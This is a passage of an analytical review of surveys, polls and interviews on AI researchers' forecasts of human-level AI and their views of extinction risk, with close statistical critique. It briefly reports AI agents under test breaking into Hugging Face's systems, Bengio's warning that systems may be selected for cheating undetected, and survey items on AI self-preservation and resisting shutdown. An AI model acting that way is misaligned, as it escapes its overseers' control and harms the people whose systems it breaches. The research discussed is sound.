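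As in AI Impacts' surveys, the phrasing of the question affected forecasts more than any characteristic of the respondent. Respondents who gave the year for a set probability expected a wait about 43% shorter than those who gave the probability for a set year. (Zhang and colleagues report 57% because they read the coefficient of −0.570 directly as a percentage, but e^−0.570 is 0.57, so the wait is 43% shorter.) The regression also included how good or bad each respondent expected the long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence to be. This did not predict when they expected it to arrive, which is further evidence that timelines and views on risk are distinct.

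The most unusual part of the survey is its panel, a group of people who answered the same questions at two times. Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 participants in the 2016 wave of AI Impacts' surveys. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match the timeline forecasts of 49 to their 2016 forecasts. The team used the original definition of HLMI to keep the answers comparable.

A panel can show more about the effect of experience than a comparison of junior and senior researchers. Suppose professors with thirty years in the field expect HLMI later than doctoral students do. Experience may have made the professors more cautious, or they may have been just as cautious when they started, because people who entered AI in the 1990s learned different lessons from people who entered in the 2010s (a cohort effect). A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. A panel compares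 each researcher's answers with their own answers from a few years earlier, so the year they entered the field and the training they received are the same in both.

Between 2016 and 2019, the panel's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. This fits Brooks's argument that practical work teaches people how long things take, but three years of news about AI may have changed the panelists' forecasts even if they learned nothing from their own work.

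The new respondents of 2019 help to separate the two. They had seen the same news, but as a group they were recent conference authors, much like the respondents of 2016. Between the two surveys, the 50% date of such authors moved only from 2058 to 2060. (The 2016 figure was 2061 when AI Impacts averaged the individual curves, but Zhang and colleagues combined them in a different way.) If we take those two years as the effect of the news, the other twelve years of the panel's shift might be the effect of experience:

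(2076 − 2062) − (2060 − 2058) = 12 years

This estimate is fragile. The new respondents forecast an easier target than HLMI, so with the original definition their date might have been later than 2060, and the difference would be smaller. The shift within the panel was also not statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.10 and 0.11 on the two main tests. And it depended entirely on how the team phrased the question. Some panel members gave probabilities for set years and others gave years for set probabilities, and their median answers changed in different ways:

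| Question | People | Median in 2016 | Median in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 22 | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 22 | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 22 | 22% | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance of HLMI | 27 | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 27 | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance of HLMI | 27 | 97 | 100 |

The 22 people who gave probabilities became much more sceptical. Their median probability for the next 40 years fell by more than half, even though that period ended in 2059 rather than 2056. The 27 people who gave years hardly changed, though their median wait for an even chance of HLMI fell by seven years, more than the three that had passed. When the groups were tested separately, the change was significant in the first (p = 0.03) but not in the second (p = 0.86). The apparent delay of 14 years therefore comes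 from 22 researchers answering one version of the question, whereas a lasting effect of experience on people's beliefs should appear in both versions.

Three years also adds little experience, and only 24% of the people the team recontacted replied. Researchers with first degrees from Asia made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who did not.

The panel's forecasts concern timelines rather than risk, but the survey also included AI Impacts' question about the long-run impact of HLMI. A total of 373 new respondents and panel members answered it. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median probability of 2% and a mean of 7%, compared with a median of 5% in the AI Impacts waves before and after. Zhang and colleagues do not break these answers down by seniority.

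Zhang and colleagues could compare 68 panel members' answers to this question from both years. They scored the five outcomes from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad" and calculated each person's expected score. The average was 0.48 in 2016, slightly on the good side of neutral, and by 2019 it had changed by −0.006, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.19 to a rise of about 0.17. This is rare evidence on whether researchers change their minds about the effects of AI as they gain experience. The panel's general outlook did not change much, but its estimates of extinction risk could have risen or fallen considerably without showing up in the score. If every panel member had moved nine percentage points of probability from "neutral" to "extremely bad", the average would have dropped by only 0.18, which is within the interval.

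### The one greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that covered risk without using probabilities. In June and July 2024, the team, based at University College London (UCL), surveyed people who had posted AI papers to an online preprint archive since 2020. They invited 99,516 people, and the final dataset contains 4,260 responses. The response rate of 7.6% includes unfinished questionnaires; 5.3% of the people invited finished one.

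A total of 3,718 respondents wrote an answer to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O’Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk. The team concludes that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise existential risks", despite the prominence of these risks in the media and in policy.

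This 3% and AI Impacts' medians of 5% to 10% on the extinction question can both be true of the same people, because the two surveys measured different things.

Suppose Marta, an invented researcher who works on synthetic speech, thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. She is also certain that criminals are using cloned voices to steal money, because last month one of them phoned her mother and imitated her brother. When the UCL survey asks for her greatest worry, she types "voice fraud" because it has already affected her family and she knows how to work on it, while extinction seems remote and hard to picture. She would be among those who gave extinction 10% or more in AI Impacts' results, and among the 97% who named something other than extinction in the UCL results.

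A colleague of Marta's might put the chance of extinction at 1% and name it as his greatest worry, because nothing else could be as bad. If the whole field were like him, everyone would name extinction as their top worry and the median estimate would be 1%, compared with 10% in a field of people like Marta, where nobody would name it. We cannot work out a probability from a person's top worry, because it shows which of several competing concerns comes to mind first.

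The 3.4% also depends on how the team drew its categories. "Alignment and control", the worry that AI systems will not follow human values or stay under human control, was a separate category with 4.0%. So were "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). The team filed the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under "safety", but someone else might have counted it as existential risk.

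These five categories add up to 12%. A single answer could fall under as many as three categories, so the share of people who named at least one is probably a little lower. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of four categories about how people use AI, whose shares add up to 26.8%. If the five categories about advanced AI overlap to a similar degree, about 11% of respondents named at least one of them, slightly more than named malicious use, the largest single category. Some of these people were not thinking of extinction, so 11% overestimates how many put existential risk first, but 3.4% may be too low. Karanam, the main person who sorted the answers, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and that a larger group than the 3% worried about controlling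 future AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues do not report the answers by career stage. They compared researchers' worries by gender, sector, belief that AGI is inevitable, optimism about AI and opinion of how well the public understands it. Career stage is also absent from the thirteen main findings of the first report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025).

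Karanam found that the share of researchers who named existential risk or alignment was about 3% in both academia and industry. Researchers in industry agreed more often that the public is too worried about AI's risks. Here again, the groups differed in how often they agreed with a statement but not on a more direct measure of concern about existential risk. The share naming existential risk or alignment differed more by belief about AGI. It was 5% among researchers who thought AGI inevitable and 1% among those who did not.

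In the UCL paper, O'Donovan and colleagues cite a finding from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. They argue that their results support this for AI: "There is more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology." If so, experience might make researchers less sure of their estimates without making those estimates higher or lower. The survey shows that worries vary widely among researchers, but not that individual researchers are uncertain. Testing the claim would require comparing researchers who are closer to the technology with those who are further away. The survey asked how much of each respondent's job involved AI, which could serve as a rough measure of closeness, but the published results do not compare answers on that basis.

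### Seniority across the three surveys

The NLP, 2019 and UCL surveys measured different things, so a result from one cannot directly confirm a result from another. For timelines, however, we can combine the 2019 survey with AI Impacts' 2016 wave. In 2016, a researcher one standard deviation more senior expected to wait 10% longer for HLMI. In 2019, such a researcher expected a wait about 9% shorter. Averaging the two estimates, weighted by precision, gives a wait 4% shorter, with a 95% interval from 16% shorter to 9% longer. For a typical forecast of 40 years, that is a range of about 34 to 44 years. The two surveys measured seniority differently, one from the start of the PhD and the other from the first degree, but together they make a large effect unlikely.

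This is also a reason to doubt the panel's shift. If three more years of experience delayed a researcher's forecast by twelve years, researchers with twenty more years of experience than newcomers would forecast HLMI decades later, unless differences between generations cancelled the effect. Neither the 2016 nor the 2019 comparison shows such a gap.

There is much less to compare on risk. AI Impacts found that researchers with at least twenty years in their field were almost ten percentage points less likely than the whole sample to give "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 5% or more. The NLP survey neither supports nor contradicts this finding, because a gap of that size between senior and junior NLP researchers would be too small to appear on its list of strongest correlations and might not have been statistically significant.

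The UCL data could provide a more sensitive test, though of worries rather than probabilities. The team recorded whether respondents had a PhD, and 71% did. With 3,718 answers, a difference of about 1.3 percentage points between the shares of people with and without a PhD who named existential risk would be distinguishable from chance. A PhD is a crude measure of seniority, but the comparison would need no new data.

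## Eminent researchers and staff of the leading laboratories

People who appeal to "the experts" on AI risk often mean a few famous scientists or the staff of the leading laboratories. Surveys of conference authors reach few people in either group, because very highly cited researchers are rare and the laboratories publish only part of their work. Most of the evidence about these groups' views comes from small polls, interviews and public statements.

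### The 100 most-cited authors

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report on a questionnaire they sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. One was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. Another was the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body that accepts only published researchers. The other two were people who had attended a conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organized, and people who had attended a pair of conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he and Bostrom had hosted.

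Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine able to do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person does, an easier target than the one AI Impacts later chose. Their question about risk took the same form as AI Impacts' later question about the long-run impact of HLMI, and the worst of its five outcomes was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean for existential catastrophe | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
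|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 | 29% | 8% | 2050 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% | 2050 |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 49% | 18% | 2048 |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 24% | 2040 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 18% | 2040 |

The overall mean of 18% mostly reflects the conference-goers, who sent 115 of the 170 replies. Weighted by the number of replies, the mean was about 22% for the conference-goers and 7% for the other two groups.

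This difference doesn't clearly support Brooks's claim that practical work calms people, although Müller and Bostrom describe it as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. By their own account, the vast majority of the people at the AGI conferences did technical work, and the conference group gave the highest estimate of all. Its members stood out for their belief that the field should aim for general intelligence. For example, 46% of them thought that whole brain emulation (copying a brain's workings in software) could be among the main routes to HLMI, compared with none of the most-cited authors.

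The most-cited authors and the Greek association make a better test of eminence. Both groups consisted mainly of technical researchers, and Müller and Bostrom describe the most-cited authors as senior and older than the average academic. Their mean of 8% was slightly above the Greek researchers' 6%, so there is no sign here that eminence makes people calmer. A real difference could easily have gone unnoticed, though. If individual answers varied as much as they did on AI Impacts' extinction question in 2023, the standard error of the difference between two groups of this size would be

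23 × √(1/29 + 1/26) ≈ 6 percentage points,

so only a gap of about 12 points would show up. The 16-point gap between the most-cited authors and the AGI group is about three times its standard error and is unlikely to be chance.

Part of that larger gap may come from different beliefs about what follows HLMI. The median person in the AGI group saw a 90% chance that, within 30 years of HLMI, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median among the most-cited authors was 50%. If a catastrophe could come only through such machines, we can divide each group's estimate of catastrophe by this chance:

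24% / 0.90 ≈ 27%

8% / 0.50 = 16%

The AGI group's estimate is then 1.7 times that of the most-cited authors, instead of three times. The calculation is crude because it mixes means with medians, but it suggests that the groups disagreed more about whether anyone would build such machines than about how dangerous they would be.

Müller and Bostrom describe the philosophers and theorists as often critical of claims that AI will progress easily. This group expected HLMI about as late as the most-cited authors did, but considered an existential catastrophe more than twice as likely as those authors did.

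The 8% mean for the most-cited authors comes from only 29 replies, so one person who answered 90% would account for three of the eight points. The 71 who did not reply could affect the result even more. If their mean answer had been 2%, the mean for the whole list would be below 4%, and if it had been 20%, the mean would be above 16%.

People's views may have affected whether they replied. The invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI who had given a keynote in Thessaloniki, called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". To find out what others like him thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 17 non-respondents at random from the most-cited list and pressed them by personal email. The two who answered both expected HLMI earlier than the group's median, but Müller and Bostrom do not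 report their views on catastrophe.

In later surveys with similar questions, conference authors gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 7% (2019), 14% (2022) and 9% (2023). The most-cited authors' 8% falls within that range. Definitions and dates differ, but these figures show no clear difference between the most eminent researchers and ordinary authors. AI Impacts' later comparison by citations also found that researchers with at least 10,000 citations answered much like everyone else.

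### The poll of AAAI Fellows

Bostrom cited surveys like this one in his book, and Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, set out to rebut him with another poll. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows. AAAI elects Fellows for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years, so everyone in the sample was senior. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and ended, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

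AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results. There were 80 replies, a response rate of 41%:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published these figures in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He reasoned that 92.5% of the Fellows put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out, and that 25 years is "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

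The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They mainly objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell was himself a counterexample, since he was one of the 54 people who had answered "more than 25 years" and he was worried. Bostrom, too, had written that the median dates in his surveys put too little probability on later arrival.

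Dafoe and Russell also correctly pointed out that Müller and Bostrom had asked the most-cited authors about harm, and that more than half of them gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of HLMI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This figure combines two very different outcomes. On average, these authors gave 13% to "on balance bad" and 8% to "extremely bad" (existential catastrophe), so the milder outcome contributed most of the total.

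They suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That overstates the data in the other direction, since someone who expects superintelligent AI in more than 25 years need not think it inevitable. In a response that November, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that his article offered "unique data" but did not answer the objection that he had never asked about danger.

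The 20 Fellows who answered "never" in the poll presumably saw no danger from superintelligence, although they could still have feared a catastrophe caused by less capable AI. The other 60 could have held any view of the risk.

Even on timelines, the poll cannot show whether seniority matters, because Etzioni did not ask any junior researchers. The conference authors whom AI Impacts surveyed that same spring gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within about 45 years. HLMI is a different target from superintelligence, but a 45-year forecast for superintelligence would have fallen in the answer category that most of the Fellows chose.

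### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. Although they are at a similar stage of their careers and helped found the same branch of research, they disagree about its dangers.

LeCun told Forlini in October 2026 that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed the closed test environments, which he called "leaky and horribly designed", and said that such incidents were "totally preventable". He thought the agents had done exactly what people asked them to.

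Bengio found recent incidents more worrying. According to *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, a Chinese news article by 董 that draws on CNBC's reporting, Bengio wrote on 11 September 2026 that today's systems are already skilled enough at hacking and persuasion to do serious harm, and that they can plan over days or weeks. He also warned that companies may be rewarding and selecting AI systems that cheat without getting caught. The article gives no probability estimate from him.

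Hinton does give rough numbers. On 10 September the BBC asked him whether the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years was greater than 10%. 董 reports that he called 10% not unreasonable and said the risk was very hard to estimate. The same article opens by stating that Hinton puts the chance above 10%, which is not what he said. His earlier estimate of 10% to 20% had no ten-year limit, so if he stands by both figures, at least half of the risk he sees falls within the next decade.

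In November, Hinton told the Guardian that he did not consider himself a "doomer". 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports that he still thinks AI could bring a bright future, but that humanity may turn out to have been better off without it. He also expects a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl this year or next, such as a worldwide power cut or a hack that shuts down the global payment system for a week. Kennedy's *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (20 November 2026) quotes him as calling the new systems "alien beings" that could threaten mankind.

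Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all understand neural networks deeply, but Hinton and Bengio are alarmed about AI risk and LeCun is not. Such understanding therefore does not always calm people or always alarm them.

These three cases cannot show whether experience makes a difference on average, because that requires comparing people who have more experience with people who have less, and all three have a great deal. They do show how widely views can vary among people with similar careers. With that much variation, any effect of experience would be detectable only if the effect or the sample were large.

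Two of the three researchers Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are worried, but we can't infer from this what share of eminent researchers are. Even if the three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from 9% to 99%. They are not a random sample, because they became famous for closely related work and journalists often ask for their opinions on this subject.

Hinton's change of mind is more informative than the comparison with his colleagues. For much of his career he thought that machines more intelligent than people were far off. 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* reports that he told a meeting with European politicians in Dublin in November 2026 that he now believes they are very close. Until recently he had also expected the gravest risks to be about a decade away. He began to consider much earlier dates after learning of the forecasts of Paul Christiano,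 an AI safety researcher who sees a high risk that people will lose control of AI within three years.

Hinton was already a veteran researcher when he was less worried about AI risk, so long experience alone did not alarm him. The progress of AI and another researcher's forecasts seem to have influenced him more. This is one case and rests on Hinton's own account, but it fits the idea that arguments and events change people's views more than years of experience do.

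Geoffrey Hinton's time in the field is uncertain. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* gives it as about 44 years, implying a start around 1982, but also describes his work on neural networks in the 1970s.

In October 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, attacked the 10% figure, saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo.tv, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). Hinton answered that nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed before. Both men imply that the figure is a guess, even though it comes from a Nobel laureate. But Hinton's point also counts against Huang's claim that there is virtually no chance of AI causing extinction by 2030, and against LeCun's complete lack of concern.

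Experts were split in this way long before deep learning. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll from the early 1970s by the AI pioneer Donald Michie of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked them about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming".

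### Interviews with laboratory staff

AI Impacts found the same median on the extinction question in industry and academia, but Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey team thinks its sample probably contains too few people from the leading laboratories. This need not make the overall results misleading. If laboratory staff made up 2% of respondents when they should have made up 6%, and their mean answer was 30%, correcting the mix would raise the 2024 mean only from 18.2% to about 18.7%. The shortage matters much more for estimating what laboratory staff themselves think, since 2% of the 1,489 people who answered in 2024 would be about 30 people.

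In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report interviewing 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at a leading laboratory and four had done so in the past. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

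The interviews were about AI systems that do AI research. If each system could design a better successor, progress might speed up until it no longer needed people, a scenario known as an intelligence explosion. Of the 25 researchers, 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify all the other risks. In 17 transcripts, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

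Field and colleagues asked how worried people were about automated AI research "compared to other AI risks", not how probable they thought extinction was. A researcher who thinks all AI risks are small can still rank this one highest. The figure of 20 out of 25 is therefore consistent with the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. Some of the 25 were also thinking of dangers other than extinction, such as one company gaining a permanent lead or researchers losing their jobs and relevance (six transcripts each).

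The way Field and colleagues recruited people probably also raised the figure of 20. They invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 (14%) agreed to take part. Seven came from a literature search for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Field and colleagues tried to include dissenters, and some of the papers they found were critical of the idea, but people who consider a subject unimportant seldom write papers about it or spend an hour discussing it. Participants had also spent much of the conversation on how AI might automate research before the interviewer asked about risk.

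The most relevant finding is that views differed by workplace. Researchers at the leading laboratories mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several pointed to major obstacles. Academics were also more sceptical about explosive growth, and most of those who expressed little concern about the risks were academics.

The divide was far from complete. Sixteen transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Only nine participants were academics, so at least seven of the doubters worked or had their background outside academia. Five participants did not name automated research as a top risk, so at least four of the nine academics did.

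Among the academics quoted, the more senior were not more cautious. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, while a doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field. Two quotations cannot establish a pattern, and Field and colleagues do not compare participants by seniority.

Participants offered several explanations for the gap between laboratories and universities. A former laboratory researcher attributed it to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", having watched colleagues' objections from two and four years earlier turn out to be wrong. Sanders similarly assumes that people close to the technology can see something outsiders cannot. Bengio made a similar argument in response to Coxon's resignation. According to 董, he said that scientists at the laboratories often notice risks months before the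 public gets access to a model.

Other explanations do not depend on better information. Laboratory staff said their leaders encouraged discussion of these scenarios. One doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that laboratories depend on investors and gain from exaggerating what their systems will soon do. Some laboratory staff noted that believers are more likely to join. All of these factors could operate at once, and 25 interviews cannot separate their effects.

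The classification of the answers adds some uncertainty. Field developed the categories alone, with no one to check his judgement, and used the language model Claude to sort participants into the groups shown in the charts. The summary of the results also does not always match the counts. Field and colleagues list concentration of power among participants' most common concerns, although they found it in only six transcripts.

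### Public statements and signatures

In September 2026, staff of the leading laboratories began to give their own views. Axios reports that after Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and had just joined its board, wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of this "in the very near term".

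These statements show that some well-placed people are seriously worried, but the statements can't be averaged. Hubinger gave a probability of extinction by a certain date. Christiano said what he expects *if* superintelligence arrives without better safeguards. Coxon said that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is compatible with a 1% or a 50% chance.

They also do different jobs. Coxon helped to build the models by working on pretraining, while Hubinger and Christiano specialize in alignment. Sanders's claim is about the people who build the technology. The concern of two alignment researchers is weak evidence of what the engineers who do most of that work think, since people often go into safety research because they are already worried.

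In a post that Zeteo reproduces, Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers among his colleagues choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but that he hears the same people express fear. If he is right, public statements understate how worried the staff are. LeCun thinks the opposite problem is more serious. He told Forlini that laboratory staff who follow effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, suffer from "paranoia". Each man may be describing people he has met, but neither has counted how many of the staff fit his description.

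Zeteo collected warnings from nine experts under a headline about an AI apocalypse. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Coxon's thread was viewed more than 170 million times within days, though viewing it does not imply agreement. Klainerman, a mathematician who is sceptical of predictions of superintelligence, recalls the one-sentence statement of 2023 in which hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026.

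We can't work out what share of people signed such a letter without knowing how many saw it and could have signed. If 300 laboratory employees signed, they would be 30% of a group of 1,000 but 3% of a group of 10,000. From the signatures alone, we would know only that at least 300 people were willing to put their names to it.

Even if we know how many people were asked to sign a statement, we cannot tell what share of them agree with it. Some non-signers may have disagreed, while others may have agreed but disliked a sentence, feared for their jobs or never opened the email. If 300 of 1,000 people sign and all of them mean it, the share who agree could be anything from 30% to 100%.

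Comparing signatures from two groups can even give the wrong order. The share of a group that signs is the share that agrees multiplied by the share of those people who are willing to sign. Suppose 60% of the staff at a laboratory agree with a letter, but only one in twenty of these is willing to sign it in public. At a university, 20% agree, but three in ten of these are willing to sign:

Laboratory: 60% × 5% = 3%

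University: 20% × 30% = 6%

Concern was three times as common at the laboratory as at the university, but a journalist who counted signatures would conclude that it was half as common at the laboratory.

We also can't infer probabilities from signatures, or from agreement with a survey statement. Someone could sign the 2023 statement in good faith whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%.

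Unlike an open letter, a survey can record opposition as well as support. In the 2024 wave of its surveys, AI Impacts asked what global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. An open letter calling for a slowdown could have gathered hundreds of signatures from the last group without showing that just as many researchers wanted to speed up.

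## Familiarity with AI safety arguments

If researchers worry about AI because of arguments rather than practical experience, knowledge of the safety literature should predict concern better than citation counts or years in the field. Researchers who know the arguments tend to be more worried, but the link is weaker than it first appears, and nobody has established whether they learn the arguments first or become worried first.

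### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field ran his survey during a summer fellowship on AI safety in Cambridge. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of the people he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, about 100 were doctoral students in machine learning, and roughly 20 were his LinkedIn contacts. He also invited safety researchers from his fellowship programme, who make up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

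By his figures, 66.3% of respondents worked in academia (he does not separate students from professors), 16.3% in industry and 9.3% in AI safety, and 8.1% described their work in another way. These percentages fit a total of 86 people (57, 14, 8 and 7) but not 111. Many respondents evidently stopped early, since only 87 reached the final third of the questionnaire. In the table of average answers, all nine of the safety group's averages are multiples of one-seventh, so they must come from seven people rather than eight.

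Besides instrumental convergence, Field asked about three other terms from the safety literature: the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values), scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed).

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or a fair amount |
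|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share of respondents who had "heard of" instrumental convergence. At least 37% knew a little about it or more, and others had heard the name.

Respondents also had gaps in their knowledge of machine learning. Nearly all knew logistic regression, a basic statistical method, but 43% had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimization, the principle behind much AI training. Some of them probably use the principle without knowing its name, and the same can happen with safety concepts. About half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means. Since only 37%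 knew even a little about that term, at least 14% accepted much of the idea without knowing the term.

Field found that people who knew the safety terms were less likely to dismiss the risks. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. This accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05), though Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong. With 111 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.40 to −0.05.

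The seven safety researchers may account for most of this correlation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average answer to the statement that risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with about 3.27 for everyone else. The standard deviation was 1.19. If they were 8% of the sample, then being a safety researcher had a correlation with the answer of about

(1.57 − 3.27) / 1.19 × √(0.08 × 0.92) ≈ −0.39.

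Suppose the safety researchers averaged 3.5 on the familiarity scale and everyone else 1.2, with a standard deviation of 1.3, which is roughly what the shares in the table imply. Being a safety researcher then had a correlation of about 0.48 with familiarity. If knowing the term made no difference at all among safety researchers or among everyone else, the whole sample would still show a correlation of

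0.48 × (−0.39) ≈ −0.19.

Most of the −0.23 could therefore come from the plain fact that safety researchers know safety terms and worry about safety.

One of Field's other comparisons holds up better. Of the people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% (about 4 of 26) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% (about 35 of 85) of the rest. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average answer was 1.29. If all seven were among the 26, 4 of the other 19 agreed, or 21%. Excluding the safety researchers would then reduce the gap from 26 percentage points to 20, with a standard error of about 11, so the gap would be just too small to rule out chance. A reanalysis without the safety researchers would be more reliable than these estimates.

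The published results do not show whether experience predicts concern. Field recorded how many years respondents had worked in machine learning (the median for academics was about five) but did not relate experience to views on risk. He reports that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms, but this may only reflect the safety researchers' lower scores on those terms.

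### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field describes two outlooks, based on opinions that went together. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off, and that others exaggerate the danger. They also know fewer safety terms and want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent think of future systems as more like a species than software, expect them to try to preserve themselves, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

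Respondents differed on the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the idea that people can turn off AIs that behave badly, while another named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans.

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
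| We can always turn AIs off | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

These outlooks usefully describe what people disagree about, but the data do not show that experts fall into two camps. Field based the outlooks on correlations between opinions, and he would have found similar correlations if people were spread evenly between the two outlooks. The groups also differed little on self-preservation, although this belief is central to the agent outlook, and much more on whether people could switch the AI off. A researcher may accept that an advanced system would resist being shut down and still expect engineers to be able to shut it down.

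Researchers' outlook on AI may also matter more than whether they know the vocabulary of AI safety. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software has little reason to read about systems that pursue their own goals, so the outlook could cause the unfamiliarity with safety terms. Field suggests instead that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with its premises. Testing this would require explaining the premises to sceptics and seeing how many still disagreed.

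### What researchers said when they heard the arguments

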